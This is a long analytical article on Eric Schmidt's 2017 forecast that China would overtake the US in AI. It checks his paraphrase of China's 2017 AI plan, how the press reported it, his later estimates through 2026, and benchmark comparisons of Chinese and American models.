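# Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would overtake the US in AI by 2025

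## What did Schmidt say in 2017, and what did China's plan say?

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a security conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was paraphrasing the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued that July, but several news outlets reported the dates as his prediction. Later in the session he made his own, milder forecast that the American lead would last about five years, after which the two countries might be level.

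At the time, Schmidt chaired Google's parent company and advised the Pentagon. He had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In March 2016, as CNNMoney (2016) reported, Defense Secretary Ash Carter had appointed him to head a new board of outside advisers, soon known as the Defense Innovation Board, whose job was to bring Silicon Valley's ideas into the military. The conference was a summit on AI and global security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre of CNAS interviewed Schmidt on stage, and Schmidt spoke in a personal capacity.

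### Three dates and a five-year guess

Scharre asked how the United States compared with China in talent and innovation. Schmidt answered that China had announced its AI strategy "a month ago" (it was more than three months) and that he had read it. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said. By 2025 "they will be better than us", and by 2030 "they will dominate ...". In the transcript, which CNAS published as *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he then attributed this timetable to the Chinese government: "Just stop for a second. That's, the [Chinese] government said that."

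Schmidt gave his own view during the question period. An audience member cited China's capacity to spend, American immigration policy and proposed cuts to science budgets, among other reasons for pessimism, and asked how likely the United States was to still be a dominant AI player, compared with China, in five years. Schmidt gave no probability, but he assumed that "our lead will continue over the next five years" while China caught up very fast, so that by the end "we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it "hard to see how China would have passed us in that period".

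Five years from the talk is late 2022. Schmidt's own forecast therefore contradicts the first date in his summary, because if the US leads until 2022, it has not lost its lead in 2020. He gave no forecast of his own for 2025 or 2030. One could extrapolate from possible parity in 2022 and a Chinese rate of improvement he called "so impressively good" that China would be ahead by about 2025. But Schmidt did not make that extrapolation, and he also told the audience there was every reason to think American leadership could continue.

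### The plan's own wording

Quotations from the plan come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy. A trillion RMB, the Chinese currency, was worth roughly $150 billion in 2017.

| Year | Schmidt's summary | Goal in the AIDP | Target size of AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China has "caught up" | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels"; industry in the "first echelon internationally" | Core industry above 150 billion RMB; related industries above 1 trillion |
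| 2025 | China is "better than us" | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | Core above 400 billion RMB; related above 5 trillion |
| 2030 | China will "dominate the industries of AI" | Theory, technology and applications all at world-leading levels; China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Core above 1 trillion RMB; related above 10 trillion |

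Schmidt's paraphrase is close enough for 2020 but overstates the goal for 2025, which was to lead the world in some technologies and make breakthroughs in basic theory. A country can do the first while trailing in other technologies, and the State Council believed China already did. In the same plan, it described China as leading the world in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account the 2025 goal was partly met before it was set. The breakthroughs in basic theory were the harder part. For 2030, "dominate" is a loose but defensible paraphrase of being the world's primary innovation centre, though several countries can share a "world-leading level". None of the three goals mentions the United States.

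The money targets are more exact. The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year to go from 150 billion to 1 trillion RMB in ten years.

The plan also acknowledged that China lagged behind the developed countries. In DigiChina's translation, it says China had no major original results in basic theory or core algorithms and had shortfalls in "high-end chips", equipment and software. Top AI talent was "far from meeting demand". The plan listed as strengths China's second place in the world for papers and patents, its large stores of data and its huge home market.

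In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the plan's four translators differed on how seriously to take it. Rogier Creemers argued that it was "not a moonshot" because it had many goals rather than one clear objective, with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. But he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the plan, since Chinese officials commit political capital to such plans and resources follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally. For example, a Chinese firm might build the world's best language software for Chinese speakers and still have nothing to sell in English. Elsa Kania, the most impressed of the four, thought China might surpass the United States.

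### How the summary became "Schmidt's prediction"

The claim was first altered at the event itself, when Geoff Odlum, a questioner from the State Department, told Schmidt that "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020" and asked whether that concerned him. The date came from the Chinese government, and the claim was only that China would have caught up by then. Schmidt corrected neither error. He replied, "It does," and went on to dispute whether it amounted to an arms race.

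The specialist outlet Defense One ran *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, and CNAS, which hosted the summit, reposted Tucker's article (2017) under the same headline. Military.com ran *Google Exec: China to Outpace US in Artificial Intelligence by 2025*, and its article opened with Schmidt himself saying that China will be ahead "in just seven years" unless America changes its mindset. Both articles were better than their headlines, because Defense One's introduced the dates as the Chinese plan's timeline and also quoted the five-year forecast, while Military.com's included the line about the government having said it.

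Other reporters were more careful, at least in part. C4ISRNET, in a report that Military Times (2017) also carried, wrote that Schmidt was "describing the plan" when he gave the dates. The Washington Examiner explained that he had taken the dates from Beijing's stated goals, but it repeated Odlum's error by including among those goals overtaking the United States as soon as 2020. Its headline also attributed the ambition to China's military. A month later, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary on the CNAS site, exaggerated the plan itself, describing it as an announcement that China "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025".

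Still, there is a decent case that the journalists understood what Schmidt meant. He did not dismiss the timetable as a boast. "Trust me, these Chinese people are good," he told the audience, and he called it crazy to treat them as second-class. Earlier that year he had watched AlphaGo, the Go program of Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the world's top player in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and he was struck that all of China's leading computer scientists had come to see it. He also pointed to programming contests, where Chinese competitors took many of the top places. C4ISRNET's reporter had the impression that Schmidt thought Beijing was on track.

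Published versions of the five-year forecast also differ. In the CNAS transcript, Schmidt says the American lead will continue for five years "and that China will catch up extremely quickly", which places the catching up within the five years. Defense One printed "and then that China will catch up", which places it afterwards and fits better with a headline about 2025. C4ISRNET reported that he predicted parity within the five years. CNAS edited its transcript for clarity, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the next sentence, about being at the same level in five years, favours the transcript's version.

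On balance, Schmidt vouched for the plan as a serious one without adopting its dates. At an April 2018 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), he again described leadership by 2030 as a goal that China "has announced publicly". The headline claim about 2025 can fairly be tested against events, but a miss would count more against Schmidt's exaggerated version of Beijing's ambitions than against his own judgement. His forecast of possible parity in late 2022 is a better test of that judgement.

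### What the warning was for

Schmidt used the Chinese timetable to get the American government's attention, because he wanted it to act. He complained that the United States had no national AI strategy, while China had published one. He compared the situation to the 1950s, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik led to NASA and Cold War fears helped bring about the interstate highways, which then benefited the whole country. "This is that moment," he told the audience. He did not much care whether fear or ambition moved the country to act.

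Schmidt specifically asked for money for basic research and for changes to immigration policy. By Defense One's figures, President Trump's budget request for 2018 would instead have cut basic science and research by $4.3 billion, about 13% compared with 2016. On immigration, Schmidt argued that Iran produced some of the best computer scientists in the world and that American policy kept them out. He wanted the US to be "more like us", meaning to do more of what it already did well, rather than copy China. For the military, he repeated his board's proposal for an AI institute, along with a move to cloud computing.

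Schmidt's forecast was therefore conditional, and Military.com's wording, "if America doesn't change its mindset," conveys that condition accurately. Such a warning is hard to judge as right or wrong, because a government that heeds it can prevent what it predicts.

### The question of motive

Schmidt's critics have argued that he stood to gain financially from alarm about China. In 2017 he was chairman of Alphabet, which sold cloud computing and AI, and he was urging the Pentagon to buy more of both. He said publicly that he expected the US lead to last five years, but in June he had given a more alarming estimate in private. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) reports that he told Defense Secretary James Mattis over lunch that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. Three people familiar with the lunch remembered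 him saying, "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels." The article also reports that Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for the board's ethics, wrote a memo of concern after Schmidt learned that Amazon was hosting a military data project and asked whether the staff had considered other providers.

Later critics widened the charge. Vanian wrote in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (2020) that Schmidt and sympathetic politicians appeared to be "stoking fears" to win research funding. The New York Times' *'I Could Solve Most of Your Problems'* (2020) put his Alphabet shares at $5.3 billion. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, listed Schmidt's AI investments and argued that he and other industry figures stood to gain from the advice of the federal AI commission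 he chaired, which framed policy as a contest with China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) instead criticized his ties to China, reporting that in 2019 his foundation had put nearly $17 million into a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a large investor in Chinese AI companies.

Some of the concerns about Schmidt's conflicts of interest have an answer. He told The New York Times that he had followed the rules, and the board's former director, who had by then gone to work for Google, called him "scrupulous and diligent" about them. At the CNAS summit, Schmidt raised the matter himself, telling the audience that he could not suggest Alphabet's products inside the military and never would. But he did praise Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with image recognition, on which Google won a subcontract. He told the House Armed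 Services Committee in 2018 that colleagues had deliberately kept the details from him because of his two roles.

The Hillhouse investment is weak evidence that financial interest shaped Schmidt's forecast. It came two years after the speech, and an investor who puts money into Chinese AI presumably believes that Chinese AI will do well. The Tech Transparency Project also reports that on a visit to Beijing in 2019 Schmidt argued for treating China as a competitor and not as an enemy, which fits his refusal to talk of an arms race in 2017. University research grants and visas for Iranian scientists would enrich Alphabet only indirectly, though he said openly that he wanted those scientists working for Google. He did have a financial interest, which is a reason to check his paraphrase against the plan, and his one clear error, on 2025, makes the plan sound more alarming than it is. But his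 interest has no bearing on whether China would catch up.

### What Schmidt took for granted

His forecast rested on the view that a country needs both skilled people and data to be strong in AI. When Scharre asked whether human capital or data was the key to competitive advantage, Schmidt answered, "It's sort of both." He said the methods were "still essentially magic" and relied on highly skilled mathematicians who could command multimillion-dollar packages in their twenties. The methods also needed enormous numbers of examples to learn from, which was why AI could handle traffic, an everyday event, far better than terrorism, a rare one. He repeated the point in his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), where he called labelled data "the fuel for AI" and said the leading companies concentrate on gathering data and people. China looked strong on both counts,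 with a vast online population and, as the contests suggested, plenty of programmers.

Schmidt was talking about AI like the systems of the day, which he described as very good at "imprecise pattern matching". His examples were computer vision, Go and the energy use of data centres. He thought superintelligence was some way off, and that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, in London.

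Schmidt's last assumption was that nobody could hold China back. Scharre asked whether the United States should keep parts of the technology from spreading. Schmidt doubted it would work, because the industry moved too fast, too many people understood the mathematics, and there was no "fissile material", nothing like the uranium or plutonium that a government can guard to stop others from building a bomb. Neither of them mentioned computing power. In his testimony the following spring, Schmidt treated it as a necessity that the Pentagon lacked and could rent from a cloud provider, but he did not suggest that it might give one country an advantage over another. The State Council had listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in the plan that Schmidt told his audience he had read, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

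## Had China caught up by 2020 or 2022, and how did Schmidt revise his view?

By most comparisons made at the time, China was a clear second to the United States in AI in 2020. It was still behind in late 2022, probably by about two years in large language models, the text-generating systems that were about to become the main measure of a country's strength in AI. The first date in Schmidt's summary of the AIDP was therefore wrong, at least as he worded it. His own forecast was more accurate, since the American lead lasted five years, but China had not reached the parity he thought possible by then. His later estimates of the American lead rose to two or three years in May 2024, fell to almost nothing by that December, and stood at about six months in October 2026.

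### 2020: first in journal papers, second in most other things

China did best on counts of research papers. The shares below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of an annual survey run from Stanford University.

| Share of world total, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI journal papers | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Citations of AI journal papers | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| AI conference papers | 15.2% | 19.4% |
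| Citations of AI conference papers | 11.8% | 40.1% |

China had led in journal papers since 2017, and in 2020 it also led in citations of them for the first time. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the Index, took the report as evidence that the two countries were becoming peers.

At conferences, where AI researchers usually present their most important work, American papers attracted more than three times as many citations as Chinese ones. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) also reports that nine of the ten organisations with the most papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were American or belonged to American firms. Journal counts also respond to policy. Jack Clark, who co-directed the Index's steering committee, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021* (2021) that China "has a stated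 policy of getting journal publications".

The conference figures for 2020 are shaky because the Index's editors had incomplete data for that year, and they wrote that China overtook the United States in conference papers in 2019. The next edition put China's share of conference papers in 2021 at 27.6% and the United States' at 16.9%, as the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported. China was still third in citations.

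Composite scores favoured the United States because they also included money, companies and chips. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, scored China, the European Union and the United States on about 30 measures in six categories. For most measures they split the points in proportion, so a region with half of the three regions' supercomputers got half the points. The United States scored 44.6 out of 100, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3. The American lead was slightly larger than in their 2019 edition (44.2 to 32.3), even though China had improved its position against the United States on more than half of the updated measures.

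Nearly all of that lead comes from "development", a category that covers AI start-ups, the investment they attract and takeovers of AI firms. Castro and McLaughlin gave it a quarter of the points, and the United States won it by 15.5 to 4.1. On the other five categories together, the United States led by only 29.1 to 27.9. Another quarter of the points went to data, where China won by 11.6 to 8.0, partly because it had more broadband subscriptions and mobile payment users. Records of what people buy are useful for AI that predicts what they will buy next, but much less useful for training a language model. Which country led in supercomputers depends on the measure. China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest in 2020 and the United States 113, but the American machines had more computing power in total.

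An index by Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, gives a baseline from around the time of Schmidt's speech. It appeared in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding averaged each country's share of the world total in hardware, data, research and the commercial sector, and got 33 for the United States and 17 for China. China led only in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users. He calculated that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other factors for China to match the US score (his published figures imply a little over five).

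Ding called his index a rough guess, and one of its components, start-up funding, was soon out of date. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, and American ones received 38%. By 2019, according to Castro and McLaughlin, Chinese AI firms were raising about 40% as much as American ones.

These comparisons measured what goes into AI, such as researchers and investment, or counted publications about it. None tested Chinese AI systems against American ones. Ding (2023) later raised a different problem with such measures in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, where he argued that assessments centred on innovation mislead about a country's ability to turn new technology into economic growth.

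China seems to have roughly met the AIDP's 2020 goal of an industry in the "first echelon internationally", since it was second in the world. But it was still behind the United States, and Schmidt did not think it had caught up. In his *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2020), he told the House science committee in January that "by most estimates" the United States was the global leader. He cited British news company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which used 150 indicators and gave the United States almost twice China's score.

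### Late 2022: the arrival of ChatGPT

Schmidt's five years ended on 1 November 2022. On 30 November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no Chinese company had a comparable product on the market. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Baidu didn't open Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of August.

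Release dates are a crude measure, partly because Chinese companies needed official approval before a public launch. A better clue is GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released in August 2022. The researchers aimed to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced a little over two years earlier, in May 2020. One model is weak evidence, but Schmidt gave a similar estimate. In October 2023 he told an audience at Harvard that China had been "late to the party" and was "a couple years behind", according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*. The four firms he placed at the forefront (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic) were all American.

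Others thought the gap was smaller. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank on technology policy, described the two countries as "neck and neck" in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and reported that some Chinese models beat American ones on bilingual benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks depend partly on skill in Chinese, which American developers had less reason to work on. The results also don't show how the two countries compared in late 2022, because most of these Chinese models didn't exist yet.

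China did catch up in computer vision, one of Schmidt's main examples in 2017. He told senators in February 2021 that "the Chinese are well ahead in areas like face recognition", according to the South China Morning Post. That October the Pentagon's former software chief, Nicolas Chaillan, went further and told the Financial Times that China had already won. Someone who judged the two countries in late 2022 by the AI of 2017 could reasonably have called them level, but ChatGPT changed what people were comparing.

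### What Schmidt said about the gap from 2020 to 2026

Schmidt's later estimates are best documented for 2020 and 2021. Besides the House testimony, the sources include a Brookings Institution webinar transcript, *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020), and a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing record, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022). Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise the government, and co-signed the opening letter of its final report, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. Vaswani's article *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt* (2020) covers a BBC interview with Schmidt from September 2020.

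From 2023 on, the evidence is mostly journalism. Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, quoted his estimate directly from a Bloomberg interview. An article in The Harvard Crimson and Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* report his biggest change of mind, but they mostly paraphrase him. For 2025, *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*, a reposted news item, covers his appearance at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and Chang's *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* covers a Harvard forum in December. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), whose title puts the gap between Chinese and US AI at only six months, reports on a San Francisco conference in October 2026.

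One statement by Schmidt is hard to date. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on his dislike of China's open-source AI, places it in May 2026, at the second AI expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank he chairs. A post by the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) confirms that he spoke about competition with China at one of its events early that May. But its second expo was in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported him describing a hypothetical rival about six months behind the United States. The statement could well be a year older than IT之家's date.

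| Date | Schmidt's estimate | Reason he gave | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | US leads; China overtaking in five to ten years is "about right" | China's supercomputers, 5G network and highly cited papers | Schmidt |
| July 2020 | China "now the leader in key categories" | Face recognition combined with mobile payments | Brookings Institution |
| September 2020 | US still ahead, but the gap is narrowing fast | Weak US funding of basic research; Chinese focus on new techniques | Vaswani |
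| February 2021 | US "one or two years ahead" | AI ideas spread quickly through open-source work | South China Morning Post |
| March 2021 | China a peer in many areas, with the ambition to lead within a decade | China's plans, resources and progress | Schmidt and Work |
| October 2023 | China "a couple years behind", but "they're going to win" | Behind because of chips and a lack of Chinese-language data; will win because its people are capable | Harvard Gazette |
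| May 2024 | US ahead by "two or three years probably" | China's shortage of chips | Barinka and colleagues |
| November 2024 | US falling behind | Chinese subsidies, electric power and enough chips | The Harvard Crimson |
| December 2024 | China has caught up over the past six months | None reported | Fox Business |
| 2025 | Chip limits hold back China's pursuit of human-level AI, but the US is losing ground | China's focus on open models and on applying AI | *'Major Geopolitical Issue'* |
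| December 2025 | China may fall behind | Restricted access to funding | Chang |
| June 2025 or May 2026 | Gap under six months | Top models built on weaker chips, with software to compensate | IT之家 |
| October 2026 | Gap about six months | None reported for the gap; China is ahead on cost and speed of deployment | China Daily |

### A lead that grew and then vanished

In January 2020, Schmidt came closest to making, in his own words, the prediction that headline writers had given him in 2017. He endorsed Tortoise's projection that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years, or between 2025 and 2030, based on his own experience of China's technology community. His evidence was selective. He told the committee that China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States, without mentioning their total computing power. He also relied on a 2019 projection by the Allen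 Institute for AI, an American research institute, that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025.

A year later he was vaguer, writing in his prepared statement for the Senate hearing that China "could surpass" the United States within the next decade. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* gave the same time frame, with the condition "if current trends do not change". In October 2023 he told the Harvard audience that China was going to win, but the Harvard Gazette reported no date.

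Schmidt's own estimates of the American lead grew from one or two years in February 2021 to two or three in May 2024. These were rough figures given in conversation, and the difference may mean little. But they do not show the gap closing, although he had been warning since 2017 that China was catching up very fast. In May 2024, a year and a half after his date for possible parity, he called the American lead "an eternity".

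Schmidt attributed the longer lead mainly to chips. Data had looked like a Chinese strength in 2017, but by October 2023 he was also listing it among China's problems, because Chinese developers could not find enough Chinese text to train language models.

He reversed his view within about six months. In November 2024 he told another Harvard audience that the US government had expected to hold China back by restricting hardware, "and it worked for a while", but that Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". In December he told ABC News that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable". Neither The Harvard Crimson nor Fox Business reported a benchmark or other measurement as the basis for this change.

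The reversal may be smaller than it looks. "Falling behind" is the Crimson's wording, and the quotations it printed show only that Schmidt thought America had "screwed up" and that China had enough chips to compete. "Caught up" could loosely mean that China had gained a lot of ground. Schmidt's later account supports this milder reading. In October 2026, according to China Daily, he recalled a gap of one to two years "a year or two ago", which, taken literally, includes the months when he was reported as putting China level or ahead. But in May 2024 he had claimed a larger gap of two or three years, so he may have misremembered.

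The most recent trend in Schmidt's estimates depends on when he made the undated remark. If he put the gap at under six months in June 2025, then by his estimate China gained no ground on the United States in the sixteen months to October 2026. If he said it in May 2026, the gap may still have been shrinking until recently. He had reportedly also given Mattis a figure of six months in 2017.

From 2025 he also distinguished more clearly between building the most advanced AI and using it. At the All-In Summit he argued that chip restrictions had constrained China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. But he worried that most of the world would adopt China's open models, which anyone can download, over closed American ones. LongPort's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* quotes him as saying that the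 Chinese were "applying it to everything". In October 2026 he again forecast that most of the world would adopt Chinese models. On this view the United States can have the best models and still lose much of the market, so some of his apparently conflicting statements are compatible.

Schmidt's December 2025 warning about Chinese funding is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. It was at least the third time in just over two years that he had spoken at Harvard about China's prospects. He had first expected China to win, then reportedly said it was ahead, and now thought it might fall behind for lack of money.

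### The warning that stayed the same

Schmidt's message to the American government barely changed throughout. In January 2020 he told Congress that without serious investment the country stood to lose its lead by the end of the decade. The next month he urged the government in a New York Times op-ed to "get back in the game in a serious way", according to The Next Web's *Eric Schmidt says big tech needs government help* (2020). That September, as Vanian reported, he warned that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent more on research. The NSCAI letter asked for $40 billion for AI research and development and, like his 2017 speech, cited the interstate highways as a model. Even in May 2024, when he called the American lead an "eternity", he thought China was ready to win if it could get the hardware.

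Schmidt explained part of his reasoning in a 2021 Hoover Institution podcast, *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War*. Unlike some China scholars, he had decided to "just believe what they say", because China publishes its goals. When a host suggested that Beijing might back the wrong technologies, he replied that "praying that your competitor is going to fail is not your best strategy". This is sensible advice for a government preparing for a rival but a poor way to forecast, since official plans often fail.

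Schmidt also argued that a gap of any size was worth worrying about. In November 2024 he said that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would gain a profound advantage, because such a system could do scientific research far faster than people can, and that a lead of even a few months could "get amplified". If he is right, a six-month lead is valuable and easy to lose. But almost any estimate of the gap would then have justified the same warning, so his steady warnings are weak evidence about whether China was catching up.

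His advice did change on one important point. In 2017 he had doubted that the United States could stop AI from spreading, but by July 2020 he was describing an "emerging consensus" on the commission that hardware was more worth protecting than software. In the Hoover podcast he wanted America to stay two generations ahead of China in semiconductors. He repeated this to CBS News in April 2021, as Borak reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns the US must invest in semiconductors*. He later explained China's lag in 2023 and early 2024 mainly by restrictions on chips, and its recovery mainly by its success in getting around them.

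## Were Chinese models better than American ones by the end of 2025, and are they now?

Chinese models were not better than American ones at the end of 2025, and they are not better now. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones in general ability, so the 2025 date in Schmidt's summary was wrong as he worded it. In late 2026 estimates of the lag ranged from about three months for general ability to six or seven months for cybersecurity. China led in some narrower categories, most importantly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

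### Points and months

Two common measures compare the best American and Chinese models. The score gap is the difference between their scores on the same test on a given date. The time lag is how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current level.

A small score gap can hide a sizeable lag. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between competing models' answers and their votes are turned into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The percentage is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing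 either model.

By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The top American rating had risen by 98 points in the previous 13 months, so 39 points is roughly five months of American progress.

Time lags are easier to interpret, but they fluctuate because a lag grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model comes out, then drops at once. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the month in which Schmidt reportedly said China had caught up. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, put the model 9.8 months behind. DeepSeek released its R1 model a month later, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a related index from the same company, put it only 130 days behind. On Arena, R1 was just five points short of the best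 American model in February 2025.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier in August 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models that were about two months old, and its lag on the Artificial Analysis scores was similar, at 2.2 months.

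Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's results, with GPT-5.5 the strongest American model in the comparison:

| Tasks solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
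| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

CAISI combined its results into a single score using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student's mark depends both on the student's ability and on how hard the questions were, and the method estimates the two together. CAISI treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

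p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so CAISI finds the values that best fit the models' results on the tasks. A task that few models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Since every task is on the same scale, models can be compared even if they took partly different tests. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

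CAISI then scaled the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The formula gives each model a single ability, so a stronger model must have better odds on every task, and by the same factor. But V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and far behind it in cybersecurity, so the overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally. In a score built only from the nine benchmarks on which CAISI reported V4 Pro's results, the three where it did worst would carry half the weight and the three mathematics tests would carry a fifth. A score based mostly on mathematics would show a much shorter lag.

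The formula also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well, and that no model succeeds by guessing, although GPQA is multiple choice. It does not adjust for a model having seen some of the tasks during training. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, covers chance variation but not these problems.

Prior exposure is probably the most serious of them, because developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. V4 Pro did badly on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *How far behind are open models?* describes the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro did worst on the cybersecurity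 challenges, which are public.

SPAR, an AI safety research programme, found that the scores developers reported were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This comparison doesn't settle whether Chinese developers train their models more heavily for public tests, which would raise their independent scores too.

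CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. On unfamiliar tasks, the gap is probably closer to eight months than two.

### The end of 2025

CAISI had first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, when it compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

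In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi had the highest score on one mathematics test, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%, and was three points behind GPT-5 on graduate-level science. It solved 40.0% of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. In software engineering it scored 56.2%, compared with 66.7% for the best American model.

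These comparisons may understate the American lead at the end of the year, because GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were no longer the newest American models. Google released the stronger Gemini 3 Pro twelve days after K2 Thinking came out.

CAISI may be biased, because it is part of the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the September results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Outsiders also cannot rerun CAISI's private tests. In its favour, CAISI published results in which Chinese models did well, and it checked its set-up for V4 Pro by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. These concerns are still a good reason to look for estimates from elsewhere.

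Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. This lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023. At the time, Schmidt estimated the American lead at two or three years.

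At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154 points. The best Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all scored around 145. None had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was more than eight months, slightly longer than average. The margins of error are several points wide, but most of these models fall clearly short of Gemini even at the top of their ranges.

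CAISI and Epoch AI agree that Chinese models were behind American ones at the end of 2025. But Epoch's data show a clear Chinese lead among open-weight models, where Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 and the best-known American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.

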